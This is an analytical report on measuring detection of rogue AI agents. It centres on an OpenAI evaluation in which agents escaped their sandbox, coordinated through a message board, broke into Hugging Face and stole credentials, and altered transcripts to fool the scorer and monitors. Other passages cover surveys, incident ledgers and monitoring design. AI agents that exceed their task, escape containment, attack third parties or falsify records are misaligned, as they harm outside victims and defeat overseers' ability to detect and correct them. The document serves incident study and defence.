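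The attack was weakening before Hugging Face stopped it. Recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. They also found that the attack had produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer. If the agents had had longer runs and Hugging Face had reacted just as fast, its dwell time would have been the same but the damage might have been greater.

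### Dwell time at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents misbehaved over a much longer period, and different parts of the company learned about different parts of it.

| From | To | Length | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the package server, 26 June 20:15 | Security incident opened, 5 July 19:50 | 9.0 days | How long did it take to recognise the takeover of the server? |
| First secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | Link to Hugging Face found, 20 July | 9 days | How long did OpenAI not know that its agents had broken into another company? |
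| Renewed internet access, 8 July 00:06 | Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July 17:37 | 11.7 days | How long did the second escape continue before OpenAI acted? |
| First internet access, 26 May | Link to Hugging Face found, 20 July | 55 days | How long after the first escape did OpenAI learn where such escapes had led? |
| First known attempt, 8 May | Link to Hugging Face found, 20 July | 73 days | How long did the whole pattern of misconduct last before OpenAI knew its worst result? |

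All five figures are correct, and the longest is about 30 times Hugging Face's 2.4 days. Anyone who uses one of them in a headline as "the dwell time" would need to specify what it measures.

One could also argue that the dwell time was close to zero, because an internal team noticed the forbidden internet access at about the time it first worked, on 26 May. But OpenAI does not report that anyone concluded in May that this was an incident, or that the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June did so, although they found the message board. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes both events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

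The results also depend on whether the events are recorded as one incident or two. With two records, OpenAI took 9.0 days to recognise the June takeover and 11.7 days to act on the July escape. With one record, dwell time is 58 days, from the first unauthorised action, the attempt on 8 May, to recognition on 5 July.

A single record probably fits the facts better. The July agents needed a new flaw, but they found it in the same server and used it for the same purpose. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed. With a single record, however, the break-in at Hugging Face came after recognition, so it would affect time to containment but not dwell time.

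On 5 July, OpenAI staff rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws they knew about and reported one of them to the software's maker. The incident may have looked contained at that point. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

OpenAI blocked the evaluation and most outbound traffic on 20 July, 73 days after the first attempt. It shut down the last known model from the same family on 29 July, 82 days after that attempt. The earlier date better marks containment if the remaining model could no longer reach anything outside its environment.

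### Signals that nobody connected

The alert on 27 June came between 4 and 28 hours after the agents took over the package server, which is a fairly good time to first alert for the takeover. Measured from the first internet access in May, the time to first alert is about 32 days.

The July escape took longer to produce an alert. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and the next alert that OpenAI reports came 11.5 days later, on 19 July. That alert concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI describes the attack on those systems as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. An OpenAI record of the Hugging Face break-in alone would therefore contain no first alert.

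OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favourite detail of the case. For measurement, this means the record should list "investigation of another alert" and "outside party" as the means of discovery.

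The most serious damage at OpenAI came after the alert. At 14:43 on 19 July, 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert fired, agents obtained credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. A report that gave only time to first alert would leave out this delay.

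According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools also flagged something during the attack, but none of the signals got a high enough severity rating, and nobody combined them in time to see the whole attack. Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its alerts correlated the signals. Both accounts could be right if the correlation came late.

This affects how the 2.4 days divide between the measures. Suppose the first weak signal fired two hours after the agents got in and the combined alert fired on Monday morning. If the weak signal referred to the agents' activity, time to first alert is two hours and most of the delay is time to recognition. If the organisation counts only the combined alert, time to first alert is about two days. Dwell time is the same either way, but counting the weak signal shows more clearly where the problem was.

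The attack also ran over a weekend, since 11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face afterwards made sure that a serious signal would page someone on any day, which suggests that staff had not been responding to weekend signals until the working week.

### What the logs could and could not show

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, but that number doesn't measure logging coverage because nobody knows how many actions there were in total. The daily counts from noze are 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, for a total of 17,613. At least 4,914 of those actions, or 28%, came before the agents had entered a production server.

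The count also does not measure damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed or led nowhere. An employee who worked on the timeline told Fortune that the agent made all its destructive cloud requests in a mode that only simulates the result.

Much of the reconstruction depended on luck. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine the agents used as a base. Staff matched these with the company's server records, which would otherwise have been their only source. Hugging Face could use the overlap between the two sets to estimate its logging coverage by capture–recapture.

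Some of the records were unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, and investigators found the rest after working out the encryption key. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets from the first search, the other three-quarters would still have worked. This is a good reason to replace every credential an intruder could have reached, including those that don't appear in a search.

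Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, a problem few response plans would have covered. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and used it to decipher most of the encrypted material. The delay does not affect dwell time, because the intrusion had already been recognised, but it can slow the search for other compromised systems.

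Outsiders could also see part of the attack. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-monitoring team found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The team catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510. The files cover 8 hours 36 minutes of the campaign's most active stage, about 8% of its 108 hours. Hugging Face had automatically sent the same files to a malware-scanning service, but a malware scanner isn't built to recognise stolen configuration files.

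OpenAI had the opposite problem. It had stored long transcripts in which agents wrote down what they were doing and why, but until then it had mainly monitored such reasoning in internal coding agents. Logging coverage of the evaluation may therefore have been high even though monitoring coverage of the agents' reasoning was probably close to zero.

The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. The agents believed the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved each task, so they looked for ways to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated showed, in places, a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

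These statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's. Until someone compares the records, an analyst should treat the affected transcripts as incomplete. If the 7% rate held in a random sample of 200 transcripts, about 14 would show at least one false command, and a check for empty fields would catch none of them.

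### How well people understood what they saw

On 27 June, staff knew several things an alert should explain, including which evaluation the agents belonged to and that the agents were using the package server to get into the network. Staff did not report the administrator rights that the agents had gained the day before, which responders found on 5 July. OpenAI does not reproduce the alert, so readers can't judge whether a clearer one would have changed the decision to let the evaluation run.

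The responders found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that its existence was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Those leaders approved or oversaw a recovery that dealt with the server but did not examine the agents' cooperation. Even when an alert is fully explained to the person who reads it, the explanation may not reach the person who decides how to respond.

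When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew which kinds of data and credentials the agents had reached, but not which model was behind them, who was running it or what its instructions were. OpenAI had that information in its transcripts but did not yet know that anyone needed it. It took another four days and an unrelated alert to connect the transcripts with Hugging Face's findings.

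### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They are the main independent source for the scale of the attack, which they put at about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack itself.

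OpenAI limited the reviewers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the events in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and the company's response. They therefore could not confirm what the internal team saw in May, why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or how OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face. The evidence for these points, and for the long dwell times that depend on them, is OpenAI's own account.

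Their data had gaps even within the permitted dates. OpenAI provided a wider set of transcripts after they pointed out that the earlier ones were incomplete, but a small part of the activity was still missing. The times in their charts are reconstructed and may be slightly off. There was also too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. This matters little for the finding that hundreds of agents took part, but exact counts deserve more caution.

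OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and let them quote at most 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning. They say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

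### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It says the current system would have "paged our security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, that would put the page before 04:38 on 10 July.

The timing is plausible because agents had reached the internet by 00:06 on 8 July, which would have given the monitor more than 52 hours to detect something. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and even a nightly check would have had two chances to detect it.

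The agents also made detection easier by writing openly about their plans. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Even a simple monitor can flag a transcript in which an agent says this.

A monitor did not have to be very good to catch at least one of the agents, because there were so many of them. Within a few hours, more than 50 had found the main message board. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of 50 agents, and those chances were independent, the probability of flagging at least one would be 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The true probability would be lower because the agents were similar, so a monitor that missed one would be more likely to miss the others.

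OpenAI also reports preliminary experiments on a different system, which reviews risky tool calls before they run. This system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. That supports the idea that a model can recognise this conduct, but the experiments didn't test the system in the claim.

The claim is a single sentence that omits the number of transcripts tested, the threshold for a page and the number of false pages. The number of false pages is the most serious omission. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, all assigned to attack software. If 20,000 of them behaved properly and the monitor wrongly paged someone about 1% of those, staff would have received 200 false pages. They might then have been slow to reach the true page, or mistaken it for another false one.

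The monitor may also have been designed with knowledge of this incident. OpenAI says that hindsight helped it get better at finding similar behaviour when reviewing old transcripts. If any of that work went into the monitor, a test on the same incident shows that OpenAI has learned from it, but not that the monitor would have worked before anyone knew about message boards or that it would detect the next unexpected behaviour.

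A retrospective test also assumes that the monitor was running on the evaluation and that the agents would have written the same things with it running. OpenAI is still extending the system and aims to cover every workload in which a model uses tools. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to alter the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A model that expects a monitor to read its reasoning might write less.

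Even a perfect monitor would only have alerted staff, who would still have had to decide what to do. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and staff traced it to the right evaluation and let it continue. The company now expects staff who are paged to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This is an improvement, but the staff in June already knew where the activity came from. Under the new rule, they might still have judged it to be normal for a hacking test.

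OpenAI could make the claim much stronger by keeping the monitor's settings fixed and running it on a large, unsorted set of transcripts from before and after July, including harmless ones. It could then publish how soon each incident triggered a page and how many false pages staff would have received per day. It would have to plant a test event on a weekend to find out whether anyone would stop the run.

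## Why published figures cannot be set side by side

Published figures for dwell time measure different things. Mandiant gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, based on the dates of real break-ins. Akeyless' *The 2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security Report* (2026) gives an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised AI agent, but Akeyless, which sells identity security for agents, asked people how long they thought detection would take. The two figures therefore do not show that organisations notice a bad agent 24 times as fast as a human intruder. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports a median of 70 days from a ledger of agent incidents that the company Manifold Security keeps, but that period ends only when a company publishes an account of the incident.

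| Figure | Type | Sample | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 14 days | Median of real intrusions | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | The intruder gets in | Someone detects the intrusion or the intruder announces it |
| Akeyless, 14 hours | Mean of estimates | 400 IT and security staff | Someone compromises an imaginary agent | "Detection", however the respondent understood it |
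| Manifold, 70 days | Median of real incidents | 59 incidents that became public | The agent takes its first harmful action | The company discloses the incident |

### Mandiant's 14 days

Mandiant's data cover only intrusions that somebody found and that Mandiant investigated. Dwell time ends when the victim learns of the intrusion, even if the attackers reveal it themselves. In 44% of ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, slightly more often than from its own staff (41%). If a gang demands its ransom after five days instead of ten, the victim's dwell time halves even though its detection has not improved.

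Mandiant's publications give two explanations for the rise from 11 days to 14. Kutscher links it to attackers getting better at evading defences, while the executive edition of the annual report links it to the number of espionage and North Korean IT-worker cases, which had a median of 122 days. The second explanation could hold even if no attacker became harder to find, for example if the criminal intrusions were identical in both years but the second year had more espionage and IT-worker cases.

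| | Criminal intrusions (days) | Espionage cases (days) | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 17, 20, 25 | 122 | 11 |
| Year 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 17, 20, 25 | 122, 122, 122 | 14 |

Two more espionage cases raise the median from 11 days to 14. Even if defenders had found every criminal intrusion a day sooner in year 2, the median would still have risen to 13 days.

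A change in the mix of cases probably contributed to the three-day rise in the dwell time Mandiant reported. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the threat clusters it observed, and financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. But a threat cluster is a set of related activity that Mandiant attributes to one actor, and one cluster can account for a single case or for dozens. These percentages therefore don't give the share of investigations, and a reader can't work out how much of the rise came from the mix. Mandiant also found slightly fewer incidents discovered within a week and more that lasted between a week and six months, which fits both a changed mix and slower detection.

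The figure is a reasonable guide to how Mandiant's own caseload changes, but it is a poor baseline for agents because people carried out nearly all of these intrusions. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a very different case, from another Mandiant report. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests to other software in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions. No attacker was involved, so the incident would not belong in a sample of targeted attacks. At the same rate, a dwell time of 14 days would mean five million requests and a bill of about $17 million, so such a loop would presumably be noticed much sooner.

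An agent that quietly misuses valid credentials could go undetected for much longer. North Korean IT workers may be the closest human equivalent, since they also have legitimate accounts, but their 122-day dwell time reflects a deliberate effort to stay hidden, which many misbehaving agents don't make.

According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October that define a category for incidents without an attacker, the "control incident". The term covers significant actions by a highly capable agent that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight and that no operator or adversary directed. Few of these incidents would reach Mandiant as targeted attacks. The Hugging Face intrusion might have if the victim had hired Mandiant, which would then have counted it as an ordinary break-in.

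### Gravitee's 52%

A widely repeated figure for the mean monitoring coverage of AI agents is 52%. *How to Measure AI Agent Security Coverage*, a post by Bhagyashree on the blog of the security vendor Akto, attributes it to Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents.

For Gravitee's December 2025 survey, the polling firm Opinion Matters questioned 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK, all in senior technology posts at organisations with more than 250 employees, according to IT Brief UK. Gravitee (2026) reported that 47% of agents were not actively monitored or secured. But CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue*, which covers the same survey, puts the share at more than half and quotes a security executive who gives 53%.

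The two percentages, 53% and 47%, add up to 100, so somebody has probably confused the monitored share with the unmonitored one. If 53% of agents were unmonitored in December, coverage rose from 47% to 52% by the later survey, but if 47% were unmonitored, it fell from 53% to 52%. Bhagyashree describes coverage as having changed little.

The 52% is also an average over organisations, which can differ greatly from the share of all agents that are monitored. Suppose one company monitors 90% of its 10 agents and another monitors 14% of its 1,000. The mean coverage is 52%, but together they monitor 149 of 1,010 agents, or 15%. Bhagyashree nevertheless concludes that half of all agents in production are essentially unsecured. nocode.tech (2026) makes the stronger claim that nearly half of agents have no logs and no audit trail, which doesn't follow because a company can log everything an agent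 does and never look at the logs.

Even the correct share of agents would not be monitoring coverage as defined here, which counts tool calls.

The respondents probably could not have known the answer. To estimate what share of its agents it monitors, an organisation needs a list of them. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* reports a poll of cybersecurity leaders by the software company ServiceNow, in which only 53% of security teams had a full and accurate record of every agent in production. Yet three-quarters said they had a complete map of the systems their agents could reach. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% claimed to have a complete map without a complete list of agents. Only 31% could monitor agents in real time, but Gravitee asked a different question.

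Akto's post also miscalculates the rise in executives' confidence in their visibility of agents. Bhagyashree gives it as 15.5%, but a rise from 82.6% to 91.8% is 9.2 percentage points, or about 11%. Anyone using these figures should start from Gravitee's questionnaire and data, and treat the 52% as what senior technologists believed about the agents they knew of.

### Akeyless's 14 hours

Akeyless commissioned MRA Research to survey 400 IT decision-makers and security practitioners in January and February 2026. The survey covered US and UK organisations with more than 500 employees, many of them in finance and retail, and asked respondents how long it would take to detect a compromised agent.

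| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Our controls would prevent it | 7% |
| Immediately | 13% |
| Within minutes | 19% |
| Within hours | 38% |
| Within a day | 16% |
| Within a week | 6% |
| Within two weeks | 2% |
| More than two weeks | 0% |
| We would probably not detect it | 0% |

On the report's web page, Akeyless correctly describes the 14 hours as an estimate. Its press release, *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026), presents the figure as fact: "It takes an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised AI agent". A reader who saw only the release would reasonably assume that the figure came from timing real incidents.

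The average also depends heavily on a few people. Suppose "within minutes" means 15 minutes, "within hours" three hours, "within a day" 12 hours, "within a week" four days and "within two weeks" ten and a half days. The mean among those who gave a time is about 15 hours, close to the published figure. The 8% of respondents who chose the two longest periods account for more than three-quarters of that mean, while the median answer is "within hours".

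The zeros at the bottom of the table are the best evidence that the respondents were guessing. Almost nobody thought that their organisation would take more than two weeks to detect a compromised agent, or would fail to detect it at all. But only 44% of organisations in the survey knew where all their agents' credentials were stored, and an organisation that has lost track of a credential will struggle to notice that someone has stolen it.

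The published question doesn't define when the measured time starts or ends. One respondent may have imagined the time from the theft of a credential to an alert, and another the time from the agent's first strange action to an analyst's conclusion. The survey supports the claim that most IT and security staff expect to notice within hours. An organisation could ask its own staff the same question before a drill and compare their answers with the result.

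### Incident rates and confidence

Surveys that ask whether an organisation has had an agent incident produce very different rates.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and found that 65% had experienced at least one incident in the past year. The table lists this result with three others.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
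|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | An agent-related security or privacy incident that they "experienced or suspected" in 12 months | 88% |
| ServiceNow | An agent-related security incident in the past year (UK firms) | 88% |
| Akeyless | A suspicion that agents had accessed data beyond their intended scope | 67% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |

If the alliance's respondents were a random sample, chance would explain a difference of only about five percentage points. Most of the gap between 65% and 88% must therefore come from differences in the questions and the respondents. The two 88% figures don't confirm each other, because Gravitee's includes suspicions, so a respondent could answer yes on the basis of a single unexplained database query.

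Some respondents probably didn't know whether they had had an incident. HiddenLayer (2026), another security vendor, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 31% could not say whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past 12 months, though the company's press release calls this "over a third". A survey that allows only yes or no will count such respondents' guesses as incidents or as the absence of incidents.

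In the alliance's survey, no respondent reported an incident without material business impact, probably because people noticed or remembered only the incidents that did damage. The 65% would then miss cases such as an agent reading a confidential file without breaking anything.

The alliance also found that 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility of AI agents, although 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half of the respondents must therefore have reported both, which the alliance treats as a contradiction. For many organisations it surely is, but the answers don't establish the alliance's headline claim that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. They show only that these organisations had found such agents, because the survey could not count agents that were still undiscovered.

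Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for this survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts examined the responses. The alliance had the same arrangement with another vendor, Zenity, for a survey of 445 professionals in late 2025. Gravitee's *More AI agents now work in the US economy* (2026) announced both a new survey and a product that Gravitee sells. The sponsors helped choose the questions, which probably helps explain why Token's survey found unknown agents, Akeyless's found mislaid credentials and Gravitee's found agents that nobody managed. Sponsorship isn't evidence that anyone falsified an answer.

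### Manifold's 70 days

Manifold's ledger records real incidents, so it is more useful than a survey for studying delays. By 30 October 2026 it listed 59 publicly reported cases, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. They include escapes from test environments and attacks through the software supply chain. The median time from the first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

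The ledger includes only incidents that have become public. It therefore omits recent incidents with long delays (right truncation) and incidents that companies never reveal. The number of hidden cases may be large, since 53% of HiddenLayer's respondents admitted withholding a breach report for fear of a backlash. HiddenLayer asked about AI breaches in general, so that percentage can't be used to correct Manifold's data.

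The ledger also doesn't show how many agents were running or how much they did, so its 59 incidents could represent a high or a low rate. A rate from a test doesn't resolve this. Eurasia Review notes that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, but warns against reading this as a failure rate for commercial products, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

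Even incidents that look alike may have little in common. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* compares cases that the three organisations disclosed between 21 July and 4 August. All three happened during cybersecurity evaluations, but different control failures caused them. The article warns that grouping them together will lead to the wrong fixes. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a rival to Manifold's ledger, separates cases where an agent caused real harm from cases where researchers showed that it could. Enkrypt argues that counts that mix the two are meaningless.

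Manifold's incidents are hard to sort into comparable groups because companies disclose so little about them. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases, or about 14 incidents, and the exact model and version in 12%, or about seven. Manifold found that 92% of the core details of an agent's setup, such as its model version, system prompt (its standing instructions) and reasoning settings, were not fully public. If two companies each report that an agent deleted a database, an outsider usually can't tell whether the same model failed for the same reason in both cases.

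IT Brew quotes Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity company Trulioo, who thinks 70 days is far too long. He may be right, but the figure alone can't show what went wrong. A company with a detection problem might take 68 days to notice an incident and two more to publish an account. Another might notice in two days and choose to tell no one for 68. The ledger would record a 70-day delay for both.

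### When developers knew and when they told anyone

Two cases from 2026 have enough dates to separate these delays. In July, an Anthropic model interacting with randomly selected websites during an automated test sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Profitable Panic*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

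An OpenAI agent also accessed non-public files in Australia's Medicare statistics database and wrote files to an internal server. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* (2026) dates such activity to at least March and reports that OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, three months after detecting it. AI Central's other article gives the delay as 84 days, which would put detection on 18 June.

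| | False tip in Philadelphia | Medicare statistics |
|---|---|---|
| First action | July | March or earlier |
| Developer detected it | 28 September | About 18 June |
| Developer told those affected | 7 October | 10 September |
| Delay in detecting | 59 to 89 days | At least 79 days |
| Delay in telling | 9 days | 84 days |

Philadelphia criticised a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. A rule requiring developers to notify affected parties within a day of detection would have shortened the delay by about a week in Philadelphia and by almost three months in Australia.

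The Australian dates are less certain. The activity since March also involved other sites, including a university library, so access to Medicare data may have started later. It is also unclear what OpenAI had detected by June. If a monitor had flagged odd web traffic but nobody had yet worked out whose files the agent had opened, part of the 84 days was time to recognition.

The harm had little to do with either delay. A spam filter caught the false tip, so no investigator wasted time on it. Better detection at Anthropic would have made no difference to the murder case, but it might have stopped the same test from sending something worse to another site.

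Poor records can make it impossible to notify affected users. OpenAI's agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to OpenAI and posted them on public hosting sites. OpenAI can't match the images to the users' accounts, so it doesn't know whom to tell.

How a company classifies an incident can also determine whether it discloses it at all. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents made to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, dating back to mid-May. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about this for weeks. OpenAI replied that it had considered the edits misalignment, meaning behavior the developer did not intend, and similar to examples it had already published. By contrast, it had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and announced its part within about a day of making the connection.

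A list of OpenAI's own announcements would include one very prompt disclosure and nothing about the wiki. OpenAI conceded that neither it nor other developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and said it was working on one.

### The reporting paradox

Better logging and searches of old records can make an organisation look worse, and can continue to do so after it has dealt with the old incidents. Suppose 20 agent incidents begin at a company every year. Ten are obvious, and staff notice them within a day. The other ten are quiet, and nobody finds them in year 1.

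In year 2 the company logs more of its agents' calls and also searches its old records. It finds new quiet incidents after 30 days, along with 15 from previous years that began at least 300 days earlier. In year 3, with the backlog gone, it finds quiet incidents within 10 days.

| Year | Incidents that began | Incidents found | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 1 day |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 30 days |
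| 3 | 20 | 20 | 5.5 days |

The company's figures look worst in the year it improved most. They improve once the backlog clears, but still look worse than when the company was missing half of its incidents. By year 3 it finds every incident within ten days, yet it reports twice as many incidents as it did then, and a median dwell time more than five times as long.

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims first detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024, which Kutscher reads as a sign of better visibility. But the median dwell time also rose that year, perhaps because some of those organisations found intruders who would otherwise have stayed hidden. The change in the mix of cases could also explain the rise, and readers can't separate the two effects using Mandiant's published figures.

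The paradox also affects counts of unknown agents, because an organisation that has never looked for them can truthfully report that it has found none. In ServiceNow's poll, 24% of respondents had found unregistered agents running in production, while 82% of those in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had discovered unknown agents. ServiceNow's respondents may keep better inventories, but they may also have searched less or understood the question more narrowly.

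AI developers face the same problem when they disclose incidents publicly. Anthropic found break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and each one it published could be added to someone's count of incidents. A developer that deleted its transcripts after a week would have had far less to disclose. An insurer that set premiums by the number of known incidents and the median dwell time would have charged the company in the example least in year 1.

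## Making figures comparable

The company in that example could have warned the insurer by stating, alongside its 30-day median, that 15 of the 35 incidents came from a search of old records. Any figure for the four measures needs similar facts published with it. The table lists the minimum for an invented company that reports a median dwell time of 26 hours.

| What to publish | Example | What a reader can judge from it |
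|---|---|---|
| Definitions | First unauthorised action to recognition | Whether two clocks start and stop at the same points |
| Incident classes | 24 cases of misuse by an agent and 16 thefts of agent credentials, with a median for each | Whether a different mix explains a difference |
| Denominator | 54 million tool calls by 1,200 agents | Whether 40 incidents is many or few |
| Observation period | Incidents that began from January to June, as known on 30 September | Whether slow incidents have had time to surface |
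| Share found by outsiders | 6 of 40 | How much the company failed to notice itself |
| Log retention | 180 days | The longest dwell time the logs could show |
| Number of cases | 40 | How far chance could have moved the median |

The denominator depends on the measure. It is the amount of agent activity for incident counts, all incidents for time to first alert, and all tool calls for logging coverage. The incident rate here is 0.74 known incidents per million calls. A company with ten known incidents in two million calls has a rate nearly seven times as high, though it may just be better at finding them.

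The median's meaning depends on the share of incidents that outsiders found. If outsiders had reported 24 of the 40 incidents, the 26-hour median would mostly reflect how quickly other people noticed the company's agents and contacted the company.

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) suggests documenting each measure on a standard form that records its scope, formula, data source and date, among other things. It also advises that, where possible, the person who collects the data shouldn't be the person who owns it. But the form has no separate field for the number of cases, log retention or who found the incidents, so a company could complete it and still publish a figure that can't be compared with others.

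### Adjusting for case mix

Suppose organisation X takes an average of 1 hour to detect misuse by an agent and 480 hours to detect stolen agent credentials. Organisation Y takes 2 hours and 720 hours, so it is slower at both. Half of X's incidents are credential thefts, compared with a tenth of Y's. Their overall averages are:

- X: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 480 = 240.5 hours
- Y: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 720 = 73.8 hours

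Y looks more than three times as fast because it has fewer of the slow cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is to apply the same mix of cases to both organisations. Each organisation's adjusted mean is then the sum of *w* × *m* over all classes, where *w* is the class's share of the common mix and *m* is the organisation's mean time for that class.

| Mix of misuse and theft | X | Y |
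|---|---|---|
| Each organisation's own | 240.5 hours | 73.8 hours |
| 50% and 50% | 240.5 hours | 361 hours |
| 70% and 30% | 144.7 hours | 217.4 hours |
| 90% and 10% | 48.9 hours | 73.8 hours |

X is faster in both classes, so it is faster whenever the same mix of classes is applied to both X and Y. The adjusted hours are meaningful only in this comparison, since Y never averaged 361 hours.

The choice of mix can change the ranking when each organisation is faster at detecting a different class of incident. Suppose organisation Z takes 20 hours to detect misuse and 400 to detect theft. It averages 210 hours and beats X if half of incidents are misuse, but averages 58 hours and loses to X if 90% are. The order switches when misuse makes up about 81% of incidents, so whoever chooses the mix can determine which organisation ranks first. In that case, it is better to publish figures for the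 two classes separately and not rank the organisations.

Adjustment can also give a few incidents a lot of weight. Suppose Y's figures come from 20 incidents, and only two were thefts, which took 480 and 960 hours to detect. In the 50/50 comparison, those two account for 360 of Y's 361 hours. If the 960-hour theft had taken 240 hours to detect, Y would average 181 hours and look faster than X. An organisation that had no thefts has no mean for that class, so the comparison has to leave the class out for everyone.

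Unlike medians, the shares of incidents recognised within a set time can be combined across classes in this way. If X recognises 98% of misuse and 10% of thefts within a day, its adjusted share with a 50/50 mix is 54%. The adjusted share is often the better figure to compare, because one very slow incident can't dominate it.

No adjustment can correct for differences within a class. If Y counts every blocked tool call as misuse and X does not, Y's mean for misuse will be lower even if its staff are no quicker.

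### Three routes to comparison

Organisations can share incident records, run the same drills or let outsiders audit their figures.

| Route | What it costs | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared records | Time to code each incident, and some risk of exposing the victim | Which incidents really happen, and how long they last | Incidents that nobody found or reported |
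| Common drills | Designing the events and running them safely at every participant | Differences in speed on identical events | Attacks the designers didn't think of |
| Outside audits | Specialists' time and access to sensitive logs | Whether a figure follows its stated definition | Anything outside the agreed scope |

The best-known shared records are in Verizon's annual breach report. Verizon converts incidents from many contributors into VERIS and combines them into one anonymous dataset. It believes the combined records reflect reality better than any single contributor's, but acknowledges that they are still a biased sample.

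Anonymizing incident records makes them less useful for measuring time. VERIS requires only the year of an incident, so contributors can leave out the month and day. Without the month, analysts can't group incidents by the quarter they began or see that the recent incidents slowest to be detected are still missing. Sharing the quarter would solve most of this problem without revealing the exact date.

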